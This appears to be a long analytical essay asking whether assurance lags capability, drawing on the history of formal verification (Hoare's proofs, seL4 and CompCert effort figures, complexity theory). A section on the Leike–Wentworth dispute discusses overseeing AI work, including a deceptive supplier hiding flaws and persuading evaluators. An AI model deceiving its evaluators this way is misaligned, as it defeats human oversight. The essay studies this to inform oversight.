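# Does assurance systematically lag capability? Evidence from the history of formal verification

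## What would it mean for assurance to lag capability?

Assurance is justified confidence that a system does what people require, and the work that produces this confidence. Capability is what builders can make systems do, including how large and complex those systems can be. People often claim that assurance always trails capability, because checking a system takes longer than building one.

Some people now claim that assurance lags capability in artificial intelligence. Taylor (2026) writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI capabilities are growing rapidly, that the capacity to check them is not, and that the gap is widening. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI safety effort at the standards agency NIST and now runs an AI company. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies warned in a letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,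 that capability might outrun the ability to understand or control the systems. Neither text quantifies the gap, but the record of formal verification is long enough to supply some numbers. Computer scientists have worked since the late 1960s on this method, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification, with a computer checking the proof.

### One program, from specification to checked proof

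A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* specifies a program that divides one whole number, x, by another, y, by repeated subtraction, and proves that the program meets its specification. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For x = 17 and y = 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2 while q counts from 0 to 3, giving 3, remainder 2.

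Hoare's specification requires that, when the program stops, x equals r + y × q and r is less than y. Without the second condition, a program that only set r to x and q to 0 would pass.

The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and remains true after each round. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q.

1. Before the first round r is x and q is 0, so r + y × q = x + y × 0 = x.
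2. A round replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1. The new total is (r − y) + y × (q + 1), which equals r + y × q, so the invariant survives.
3. The loop ends only when r is no longer at least y. At that point r is less than y and the invariant still holds, which is the whole specification.

This covers every x and y at once. Hoare's formal version takes twelve lines, and each line follows from an axiom, a lemma or a rule applied to earlier lines, so a machine can check it.

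Hoare noted that such a proof describes a program's results only if the program stops. This program never stops if y is 0, because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged. A modern version by Filliâtre, in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, also proves that the program stops. It requires y to be greater than 0 and uses the fact that r falls in every round but cannot fall below zero. The programmer supplies the input conditions, the required result, the invariant and the shrinking quantity as annotations, and the verification tool Why3 does most of the remaining work. As Donaldson (2026) explains, tools of this type turn the annotated program into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be true. A tool that searches for a proof on its own in this way is called an automated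 prover.

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, takes more work to use because a person writes the argument step by step and the computer checks each step. Donaldson, who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before turning to testing, says that proof assistants are at the manual end of the field and can express an argument of any intricacy if someone has the time to find it and write it down. Automated provers save much of that labour but are fragile, and even renaming a variable can make a proof fail that worked the day before.

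A model checker explores all reachable states of a system and reports any that violates the required property, so nobody has to write a proof. The division program has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs on 8-bit numbers, which a computer can check in moments, but about 3.4 × 10³⁸ on 64-bit numbers. Model checkers can treat many states as one, but the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, which limits what they can check.

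Most software gets its assurance from testing. Klein's *Correct OS kernel?* illustrates what tests can miss with a line of code that computes x/y if x is less than y, and y/x otherwise. Two tests, with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16, exercise every branch but miss the divisions by zero at x = −1, y = 0 and at x = 0, y = −1. Fuzzing, which runs a program on very many semi-random inputs, finds more such cases and works on systems with millions of lines of code, but it doesn't guarantee that none remain.

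Klein wrote as a member of the team that in 2009 completed a proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor). The team proved functional correctness, which means that the code behaves exactly as its full specification requires. This is much stronger than a property such as never crashing. Every proof also has a trusted base, which is everything assumed to be correct without proof. For seL4 in 2009, this included the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the machine.

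### Three measures of lag

Assurance can lag capability in effort, time or scale, and the evidence differs for each. The effort ratio is the work spent assuring a system divided by the work spent building it. Delay is the time from when a system or technique comes into use until adequate assurance for it is available. Reach compares the size and complexity of the largest systems people can assure with those of the largest they build.

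| Measure | What the claim predicts | What would count against it | Constant gap | Widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort ratio | Assuring takes more work than building | A ratio of 1 or less | The ratio is the same for small and large systems, and over time | The ratio rises with size or over time |
| Delay | Systems run for years before adequate assurance exists | Assurance is ready when the system comes into use | Each new technique waits about as long as the one before | Later techniques wait longer |
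| Reach | The largest assured system is far smaller than the largest built | The two are of similar size | The assured size stays at the same fraction of the built size | The fraction shrinks |

Even without formal proof, the baseline for an effort ratio is above zero. Hoare reported in 1969 that testing often took more than half of the time spent on a programming project, and that removing errors took two thirds of the cost or more when machine time was priced realistically. Those shares imply a ratio of between 1 and 2. How the ratio changes matters more than its level. If building work grows in proportion to a system's size and the ratio stays at 10, doubling the system doubles the assurance work, and a rich enough sponsor can always pay for it. If assurance work instead grows with the square of the size, doubling the system quadruples that work and raises the ratio from 10 to 20, so no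 fixed multiple of the building budget is enough as systems grow.

The length of a delay depends on which events mark its start and end. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces program proof to a talk that Alan Turing gave in June 1949 at the inauguration of EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge. Turing proposed that programmers write down assertions about the states a machine can reach, so that a checker could verify each one separately, and that they name a decreasing quantity to show that the program ends. The idea of program proof is thus about as old as the machines, but the delay ends only when usable tools arrive, and those came much later. How much a delay matters also depends on the pace of the field. Taylor describes AI development as a process that ships every six months, and at that rate a two-year delay spans four generations of models.

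For reach, a fraction and a difference can lead to different conclusions about the gap. Suppose the largest proved program grows from 1,000 lines to 10,000 while the largest program in use grows from one million to ten million. The proved fraction stays at one thousandth, so by the table the gap is constant. But the difference in lines has grown tenfold, and someone who has to defend all that code could fairly say the gap has widened.

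A lag is systematic only if it recurs across decades and kinds of system, and if it comes from the difficulty of checking. If nobody wanted to pay for a proof, its absence is weak evidence that the proof was hard.

### The founding programme and the 1979 critique

Two papers developed the method behind the division proof. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and required that, for each command, if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out must also be true. If every command meets this condition, the local checks together prove a fact about the whole program. Floyd also described how to automate the method. The programmer would supply propositions for the entrances and one point in each innermost loop, and a "verifying program" would fill in the rest and attempt the proof. Why3 works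 in much the same way.

Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text, with the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q runs, R is true when Q finishes. He also argued that proof would pay for itself as programming errors became more expensive. But he expected that proofs of nontrivial programs would not become widespread until much more powerful techniques existed, and would not be easy even then.

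De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that no such improvement would help and that program verification was "bound to fail". They observed that publishing a proof does not settle a theorem. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a result because colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and find mistakes in the process. Program verifications, they argued, are too long, shallow and dull for anyone to read someone else's, so other people can only take them on faith or not accept them.

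De Millo and colleagues anticipated the reply that a machine could read the proofs. They thought fully automatic verifiers "out of the question", and argued that even if a programmer could submit a 300-line program and get back a 20,000-line verification stamped "VERIFIED", the programmer would not know how the program behaves outside the limits the specification assumes. They also rejected the idea that proofs of small algorithms would add up to proofs of large systems, because production software consists largely of patches, user interfaces and error messages, and its specifications can be about as large as the software itself. Their example of an untidy requirement was the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. They also argued that real programs change too often for proofs to keep up.

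Of the three measures, this prediction concerns reach. It is stronger than a claim of lag, because the prediction is that proof would never extend to any system large and flexible enough for real work. The record in 1979 was consistent with this, since nobody had yet verified a working system. But the paper argued against proof, not assurance in general. It called for software to be made reliable in the way that bridges are, through reuse, peer scrutiny and realistic tolerances, and treated this as achievable.

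The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor of the same journal. He later said that the paper made excellent observations but offered a false choice between engineering that ignores verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. He conceded that there were quite a few such supporters.

The weakest premise in the 1979 argument is that a person must read the verification. Nobody needs to read Hoare's twelve lines once a reliable checker has passed them, and one checker serves many proofs, so it can attract scrutiny that no single verification would. People do still have to read the specification, and the critics' case was stronger there. They pointed out that requirements begin as informal wishes and that no formal method can prove the step from wish to specification. Hoare's program is a small example of this problem,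 because its twelve-line proof is valid even though the program runs forever when y = 0.

Hoare returned to the programme in 2003 with *The Verifying Compiler*, which called for a compiler (a tool that translates programs into machine instructions) that would also check each program against its annotations. He listed this as an old challenge, "abandoned in 1970s", and blamed the weak machines of the time and the small, short-lived market for software. He said that a challenge of this rank might take a thousand person-years. To succeed, the project would have to produce a standard tool in a widely used programming toolset, tried on millions of lines of open-source code. *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (Hoare, 2005) gave the project fifteen more years, until about 2020.

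In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that he had correctly expected no widespread industrial use of the method before his retirement, which came in 1999. Both camps therefore predicted a lag, but Hoare thought it would end, while De Millo and colleagues thought it would be permanent.

### What the record can measure, and where it misleads

Formal verification makes a good test case because success is well defined. The checker either accepts a proof of the stated specification or rejects it, whereas testing has no natural stopping point. Some teams also logged their effort, leaving figures that few other kinds of assurance have. Klein, for example, could put the effort for the seL4 proof, which covers a kernel of 8,700 lines of C, at no more than 30 person-years.

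The record still has biases, and they do not all run in the same direction. Proof of functional correctness is the most demanding form of assurance in use. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, requires formal proofs of the design but, as Klein notes, not of the code. Effort figures for full proofs therefore overstate the effort that assurance generally takes.

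Selection has the opposite effect, because the surviving cases make proof seem to take less effort and apply more widely than a random sample of attempts would. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, reserve the term "applied" formal methods for successful applications in practice. The published literature also favours successes, since teams rarely write up proofs they abandon. Donaldson speaks of "islands of success". Teams also choose systems that suit proof, or design them to suit it. The seL4 kernel, for example, leaves file systems, networking and device drivers outside the verified code.

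The figures also include research effort, which makes them harder to interpret. The first team to verify a kernel has to build libraries and a mathematical model of the programming language, and often has to develop its own expertise; many of Klein's colleagues learned theorem proving on the job. A later project can reuse much of this, so the effort ratio of a pioneering proof is a poor guide to routine work. Building and assurance also sometimes overlap. The seL4 team did 95% of its proofs about the design and specification before anyone wrote the C code, and fixed about 150 problems in each. That work counts as assurance, but it also improved the design.

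The hardest bias to correct for comes from measuring assurance by proof alone, because software can deserve confidence without it. Hoare once asked how software had become so reliable without proof, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this puzzle the "Hoare paradox". According to Gleirscher and colleagues, both credited better programming languages, defensive programming, inspection and testing. If they were right, an unproved system may still have adequate assurance, and counting only proofs exaggerates how far assurance lags. MacKenzie wondered how long that would stay true as software grew more complex.

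## Is checking a system harder in principle than building it?

Computer scientists have proved many results about how hard checking is, and people cite them for opposite conclusions. "Checking" can mean three tasks. The first is checking whether a finished proof is valid, which is easy. The second is finding a proof of a claim, which is probably hard. The third is deciding, with one general method, whether any given system has some property, and no such method can exist for the behavior of arbitrary programs.

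### Checking a finished proof

A proof checker tests each step of a proof in turn, so a proof with twice as many steps takes about twice as long to check, however hard it was to find.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with the help of AI and is 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes. One independent checker accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80.

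The time it takes to check a proof is only roughly proportional to the proof's length, because a single step can contain a large computation. When Sutherland ran a third checker over the proof's 175,187 modules, five hit its default limit on computing steps but passed with a higher limit.

A valid proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers therefore used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the definition that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two of the proof checkers also come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities certified the result within a day of its release.

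### Finding a proof

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of a hard search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can check that they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

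Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that for some problems a computer can check a solution efficiently but cannot find one efficiently. Finding a proof of limited length is a problem in NP, since a computer can efficiently check any candidate proof.

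Most computer scientists believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*), but nobody has proved it. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof, while Scott Aaronson, another theorist, wrote in November 2026 that one now feels "not far". That same month, Anthropic published a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. The proof concerns the permanent, a function of an n × n table of numbers. It shows that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any power of n (Computational Complexity, 2026, *VP ≠ VNP*). A month earlier, OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard search problem in logic takes exponential time in the worst case. The refutation narrows the possible gap between the difficulty of finding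 a solution and that of checking one, but Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) notes that it does not make P equal to NP.

The conjecture that P ≠ NP implies that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. This would favour assurance if programs came with proofs that they are correct. They normally don't, so whoever wants to verify a program has to search for a proof, which is the harder job.

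### One input and all inputs

A hotel with ten guests and ten single rooms shows why a proof of correctness can be much longer than the thing it is about. A logical formula can describe the booking with 100 variables, one for each pairing of a guest with a room. Each variable is true if that guest gets that room. Ten clauses require every guest to have a room ("guest 1 has room 1, or room 2, ... or room 10"). Another 450 clauses rule out sharing, one for each of the 45 pairs of guests in each of the ten rooms ("guest 1 does not have room 1, or guest 2 does not have room 1"). Putting guest 1 in room 1, guest 2 in room 2 and so on makes every clause true. A computer can confirm this in one pass over the formula, in which variables appear 1,000 times.

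With an eleventh guest, the formula grows to 110 variables and 561 clauses, and no assignment of true and false satisfies it. A single assignment can't prove this, because the claim is about all 2¹¹⁰ of them, or about 1.3 × 10³³.

A proof can be shorter than a list of them. In resolution, the simple proof system behind most SAT solvers (programs that search for satisfying assignments), each step combines two clauses into a new one. For example, "A or B" and "not A or C" give "B or C". The proof ends when a step produces a contradiction. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for formulas of this kind, with one more guest than rooms, even the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of rooms. A checker could still check each step quickly, but there would be far too many steps.

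People can see immediately by counting that eleven guests do not fit, but resolution has no compact way to express counting. Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that the proof becomes short if its steps may also introduce new variables as abbreviations. So the length of a proof depends on the proof system and on whether someone has had the right idea. No one knows whether any system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula, but most theorists expect none does.

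The claim that a program is correct covers every input, so successful runs cannot prove it unless they include every input. One failing input is enough to prove that the program has a bug, and anyone can run the program on that input to check.

Even so, a claim about all cases can be easier to prove than a claim about very many. A week before Alpöge's release, another Lean project verified the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. According to a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026), that library has 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, and takes more than 240,000 processor-hours to build. The proof for every height has 17 million lines.

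### Deciding for every program

Unlimited time does not help with arbitrary programs either. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If someone had written such a program, H, they could use it to write another program, D, that works as follows.

1. D takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own text as input.
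2. If H answers that p stops, D loops forever. If H answers that p never stops, D stops.

When D is run on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "never stops". H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Correct division is one such property. A method that could recognise correct division in every program would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program p stops, one could apply the method to a new program that runs p, discards the result and then runs Hoare's division program, because the new program divides correctly only if p stops.

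This is why, as Donaldson notes, most interesting verification problems are undecidable for software with unbounded state, such as whole numbers of any size or unlimited recursion. Real computers have finite memory, so the same problems are decidable for them in principle, but the exponential number of states makes them hard to solve in practice.

### From the theorems to a permanent lag

These results concern arbitrary programs and worst cases. No method works on every program, and proofs about all inputs can be exponentially long, but engineers choose what they build and can favor systems that are easier to verify. The results therefore don't show that assurance must always trail capability, or that builders will go on producing systems nobody can verify.

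Hoare's division program stops when y is greater than 0 because its remainder shrinks in every round, and proving this doesn't require solving the halting problem. Programmers can restrict themselves to loops like that one, and some languages require them to. Rocq, for example, accepts a recursive function only if the recursion is shown to end. This rule excludes some programs that would terminate, but it means the checker never has to decide the hard cases.

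Builders also know things that a later checker would have to rediscover. Someone who multiplies the primes 83 and 97 knows that the result, 8,051, has exactly two prime factors. Someone given only 8,051 has to search for the factors to confirm this, and nobody has publicly shown that they can do so for the 600-digit numbers used in encryption. If the builder passes on the factors, the checker needs only one multiplication and two quick tests that the factors are prime. Similarly, a team that verifies someone else's finished code has to reconstruct information that it would have kept if it had written the program and its proof together.

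Worst cases may also be rare in practice. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers work fine on the problems people care about. It is also possible that P = NP, but only through an algorithm too slow to use.

Another way around the theorems is to have a program supply a certificate that each result is correct, rather than verify the program once for all inputs. For example, a program that computes the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 can return 18 with the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The user checks that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger. The user can establish this without trusting the program or reading its code.

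George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to software from untrusted sources in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may access only its own memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The supplier, who knows the code best, does all the work of finding the proof. In translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed in 1998, a tool checks after each compilation that the machine code does the same thing as the source code. Because compilers are large and change often, verifying a single translation is much easier than verifying the compiler that made it.

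Turing's and Rice's theorems limit builders too. No program can take every specification and produce a program that meets it whenever one exists, so writing correct software is also impossible to automate in full generality. Neither theorem compares building with checking, so neither shows that assurance is at a disadvantage.

These escapes require builders to give up some capability, because they rule out designs that are fast or flexible but hard to prove. A certificate also covers only the run that produced it. When builders refuse these limits, wrote the code decades ago, or are attackers who want to hide something, the verifier is much closer to the arbitrary case. Theory therefore gives more reason to expect a gap in reach than in the other two measures of lag. None of these results implies a particular effort ratio or delay.

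### The dispute between Leike and Wentworth

AI researchers have argued about the same question because they want to know whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. Leike cites the general belief that P ≠ NP, along with examples from sports, consumer products and hiring. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and a company spends far less time judging employees' work than the employees spend doing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to code but takes little time to check that it works.

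Leike's most quantitative evidence comes from peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review. In an experiment at the conference, two committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because both committees can miss the same error.

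John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, takes the opposite view. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of Wentworth's disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify, which would make delegation workable almost everywhere. Wentworth thinks ordinary household goods often have flaws their buyers never notice. A common reply is that the claim was only comparative, since a refrigerator with hidden faults can still be easier to inspect than to design.

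Wentworth's formal counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no general method can verify that any given program halts. The example is correct, but it concerns deciding a property of arbitrary programs, whereas Leike's main examples compare finding a solution with checking a proposed one. The two principles are compatible because a customer who wants a program that halts can insist on one that obviously does, or on a proof, and reject anything else.

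That answer is weaker against a supplier who wants to deceive, because an unsafe program can look obviously safe. Leike accepts much of this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, allowing that adversarial inputs may be far harder to evaluate and that, when code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it could take less work than finding a hidden flaw in it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggests that a second AI model could point out potential bugs, since a person can confirm a bug much more easily than find it. This helps with claims about one input, but the absence of further bug reports doesn't show that no bugs are left. A machine-checked proof would show that, and a deceptive supplier cannot use persuasion to get an invalid proof past the checker.

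Even then, Wentworth argues, stating precisely what a program should do is usually about as much work as writing it. This work comes before all three tasks, and how much there is depends on the subject. Sutherland shows that the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state in Lean, given Mathlib's existing definitions, compared with 17 million lines of proof. The French railway payroll that De Millo and colleagues described would need a far longer specification.

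## How much more work was proving than programming?

Complexity theory doesn't determine how much more work proving takes than programming, so we have to estimate it from projects that recorded their effort. The seL4 team kept some of the best records. Its designers took about 2.2 person-years to build the kernel. Proving it correct took about 20 person-years, or nine times as much, but nearly half of the proof effort went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Counting only the proof work specific to the kernel, the ratio is about five.

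### Where the person-years went

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes two groups working side by side. The operating systems group designed the kernel by writing a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics that a tool could translate the prototype into Isabelle automatically. This took about 2 person-years, including documentation and testing. The group then rewrote the prototype by hand in C for speed, which took another two months and produced 8,700 lines.

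The verification group worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, states what each system call (a request from a program to the kernel) must do, but not how. The executable specification, which came from the Haskell prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third description is the C code. The group connected the three with two refinement proofs, each showing that the more abstract description allows everything the more detailed one can do. Together, the proofs show that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

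The refinement from abstract to executable specification took 8 person-years and 110,000 lines of proof. The refinement from executable specification to C took just under 3 person-years and 55,000 lines. Most of the difference comes from invariants. Hoare's division program needs one invariant for one loop, whereas the seL4 team proved more than 150, most of them interrelated. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. The team had to show that every kernel operation preserves every invariant, which took 80% of the effort in the first refinement. Comparing the two specifications took the other 20%. The second refinement went faster because the team could rely on invariants it had already proved.

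Another 9 person-years went into tools and libraries, including a precise mathematical model of a large part of the C language. Writing the abstract specification and setting up the translation from Haskell together took about half a person-year.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the same totals, 2.2 and 20.5 person-years, and describe them as rough, conservative estimates. They counted most of the later work more strictly, week by week for each contributor. By 2014 the team had spent 4.1 person-years proving security properties, 2 connecting the C code to the machine code that runs, and 2.4 on other extensions. Some of these proofs took little work because the team had already proved functional correctness. The proof that programs can't change data without authorisation took 7.4 person-months, and the team estimated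 that proving it directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

The hand-written proofs specific to the kernel come to 165,000 lines. The often-quoted figure of 200,000 also includes libraries, framework and proofs that tools generated, though even the team's own web page, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, labels all 200,000 as manually written. According to the same page, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the machine.

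### Which ratio is fair

The ratio of proving effort to programming effort depends on which person-years count as proving and on how much work it would have taken to build the kernel without planning to verify it.

| Work counted as proving | Person-years | Divided by the 2.2 spent on building | Divided by an estimated 4 for conventional building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 2009 | 20.5 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
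| Specifications and proofs for seL4 only | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| The team's estimate for a similar new kernel | 6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Everything up to 2014, including security and machine code | 29 | 13.2 | 7.3 |

The fairest measure of the effort this proof took leaves out the reusable tools, just as the effort of building seL4 doesn't include developing a C compiler. The ratio of 9.3 is still right for a team that has to start without those tools.

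The team itself estimated that a repeat would take 6 person-years, assuming the same methods and a similar kernel. That ratio of 2.7 wouldn't be far above the 1 to 2 that Hoare's figures implied for ordinary testing in 1969. The ratio of 13.2 is too high, because the 2.2 person-years counted for building leave out the features and optimisations the kernel group added after 2009.

The estimate of 4 person-years for conventional development comes from SLOCCount, a program that estimates effort from the number of lines of code. Klein and colleagues also cite a team in Karlsruhe that spent about 6 person-years on a comparable kernel, Pistachio. They conclude that the Haskell prototype saved work. If so, some of the discipline that the proof required also reduced the programming effort, and dividing by 2.2 makes proof look more burdensome than it was. But an estimate from line counts is less reliable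 than recorded effort, so the ratios to 2.2 are safer.

Published summaries vary for the same reasons. In the talk *Proof Engineering*, Klein (2016) put the cost at two to three times that of high-quality conventional embedded software. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) put it at about five times. Both compare the cost of the whole project with that of a conventional one. Repeating the project, kernel and proof together, would take an estimated 8 person-years, twice SLOCCount's estimate of 4. The 22.7 person-years the team actually spent is 5.7 times that estimate.

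A much higher figure was in circulation by 2012, when an article claimed that developing software this way takes about 25 times as much effort as developing it with no verification, testing or quality assurance. Toby (2015), a member of the seL4 team, suggested on the project's mailing list that someone might have arrived at this figure by comparing the team's total, quoted in 2012 as around 25 person-years, with an old rule of thumb that a simple kernel takes about one. Toby thought it meaningless to compare the effort for verified software with the effort for "rubbish". Klein (2010) had broken the team's total down into 12 person-years for verifying the kernel, 10 for frameworks and a little over 2 for design and code, which again gives a ratio of between five and six for the kernel itself.

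### Comparing systems by lines of proof

Researchers often compare verified systems by lines of proof per line of code, because anyone can count the lines afterwards. Gernot Heiser, one of the designers of seL4, collected such figures in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the microkerneldude blog. The table below adds CompCert, a C compiler, and gives ratios calculated from the rounded sizes.

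| System | Proof tool | Code (thousand lines) | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 | 11 for the proofs |
| CertiKOS | Rocq | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 | – |
| SeKVM | Rocq | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.3 | 14 | – |
| CompCert back-end | Rocq | 5.4 | 3.7 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 2, including the code |
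| Ironclad | Dafny | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.7 | 9.4 | – |
| First Verus system | Verus | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | – |
| Second Verus system | Verus | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.4 | 4.8 | – |

CertiKOS is a kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine), and Ironclad is a set of secure applications with the system software beneath them. Dafny and Verus are automated provers, and Verus is for programs written in Rust. Heiser left the two Verus systems unnamed because he was criticising a paper that had used them in a similar comparison. A dash in the person-years column means that Heiser gave the system's size but not the effort.

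CompCert's figures come from Leroy (2009), *A formally verified compiler back-end*. The back-end translates a simple intermediate language into assembly code for the PowerPC processor, and Leroy proved that the assembly code behaves as the intermediate-language program prescribes. The proof column counts lemma statements and other supporting text as well as proof scripts. Counting only the 16,500 lines of scripts would give about 3 lines of proof per line of code instead of 5. The proof covers the 5,400 lines of code that Leroy wrote in Rocq, but not another 1,000 lines written in Caml.

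The whole CompCert back-end took about 2 person-years. Leroy wrote the program and proof together in the same system, so that figure combines the two, and CompCert has no effort ratio comparable with seL4's. The verified compiler had grown to 50,000 lines of Rocq and 4 person-years of work by the time of a later talk, *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011).

The table, read from top to bottom, seems to show that proof now takes much less work. The paper that Heiser criticised implied the same, giving ratios of 20 for seL4 and between 5 and 10 for the newer systems other than CertiKOS. Its ratio for the second Verus system was 7.5, but the corrected sizes that the system's authors sent to Heiser bring that down to 2.4.

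### What a line of proof leaves out

Heiser calls the proof-to-code ratio "a meaningless metric", and explains why with a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. Suppose the specification requires only that the function return a list of the same length in ascending order. A function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. The specification must also require that every number in the output occurs in the input, but then the function could still sort 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete specification has to say that each number occurs equally often in both lists.

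Each condition added to the specification of a sorting function makes the proof longer and harder, but the code of a correct function stays the same. A team that proves less therefore gets a lower ratio of proof to code. The ratio also depends on the algorithm, since a short, slow sorting program and a long, fast one can meet the same specification.

Among small programs, the length of the code is a poor guide to the work of proving it correct. Faria and Abreu (2023) wrote and verified ten small programs in *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment*. Their version of Hoare's division program has 10 lines of code, 2 of specification and 2 of help for the prover. Insertion sort, with the complete specification, has 13 lines of code, 10 of specification and 21 of help. Topological sorting, which puts tasks in an order that respects their dependencies,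 has 19 lines of code and needed 94 lines of help, including seven auxiliary lemmas. A set stored as a search tree has 87 lines of code but needed only 38 lines of help.

Across the ten programs, specification and help together took 1.14 times as many lines as code and tests. The ratio ranged from 0.27 for division to 4.31 for a graph problem. Faria and Abreu did not try to measure time. They knew the algorithms in advance but often had to discover how to prove them correct, and they found this work hard to predict.

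### Watching experts write proofs

*What's in a Proof?* (Jain, Barke and colleagues, 2025) measured time directly. The researchers recruited eight experts at Microsoft Research, four in Verus and four in F*, another language in which programmers write code and proof together. Six of the eight had designed or maintained the language they used. Seven worked on two of the four tasks, and one worked on three. The tasks were binary search, checking whether one list occurs inside another, finding the common elements of two arrays, and finding the difference between the largest and smallest number in a list. The researchers recorded every edit and every call to the verifier, more than 18,000 events.

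The F* users spent 55–65% of their time on specification and proof, 20–40% on the code itself and 10–20% on testing. Leaving out testing, the ratio of specification and proof effort to coding effort was between 1.4 and 3.3. The Verus users spent about 60% of their time on proof, but the researchers had given them finished code, so their sessions can't be used to calculate a ratio. They did most of their specification work in the first quarter of a session, but still spent about 10% of each later quarter on it, because they changed specifications when a proof got stuck. The F* users also mixed work on code, specification and proof, so any effort ratio depends on somewhat arbitrary decisions about which edit belongs to which activity.

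These were textbook exercises that took between 12 and 45 minutes on average, and eight participants are too few to give precise shares. Three attempts still failed, even though some participants had built the tools.

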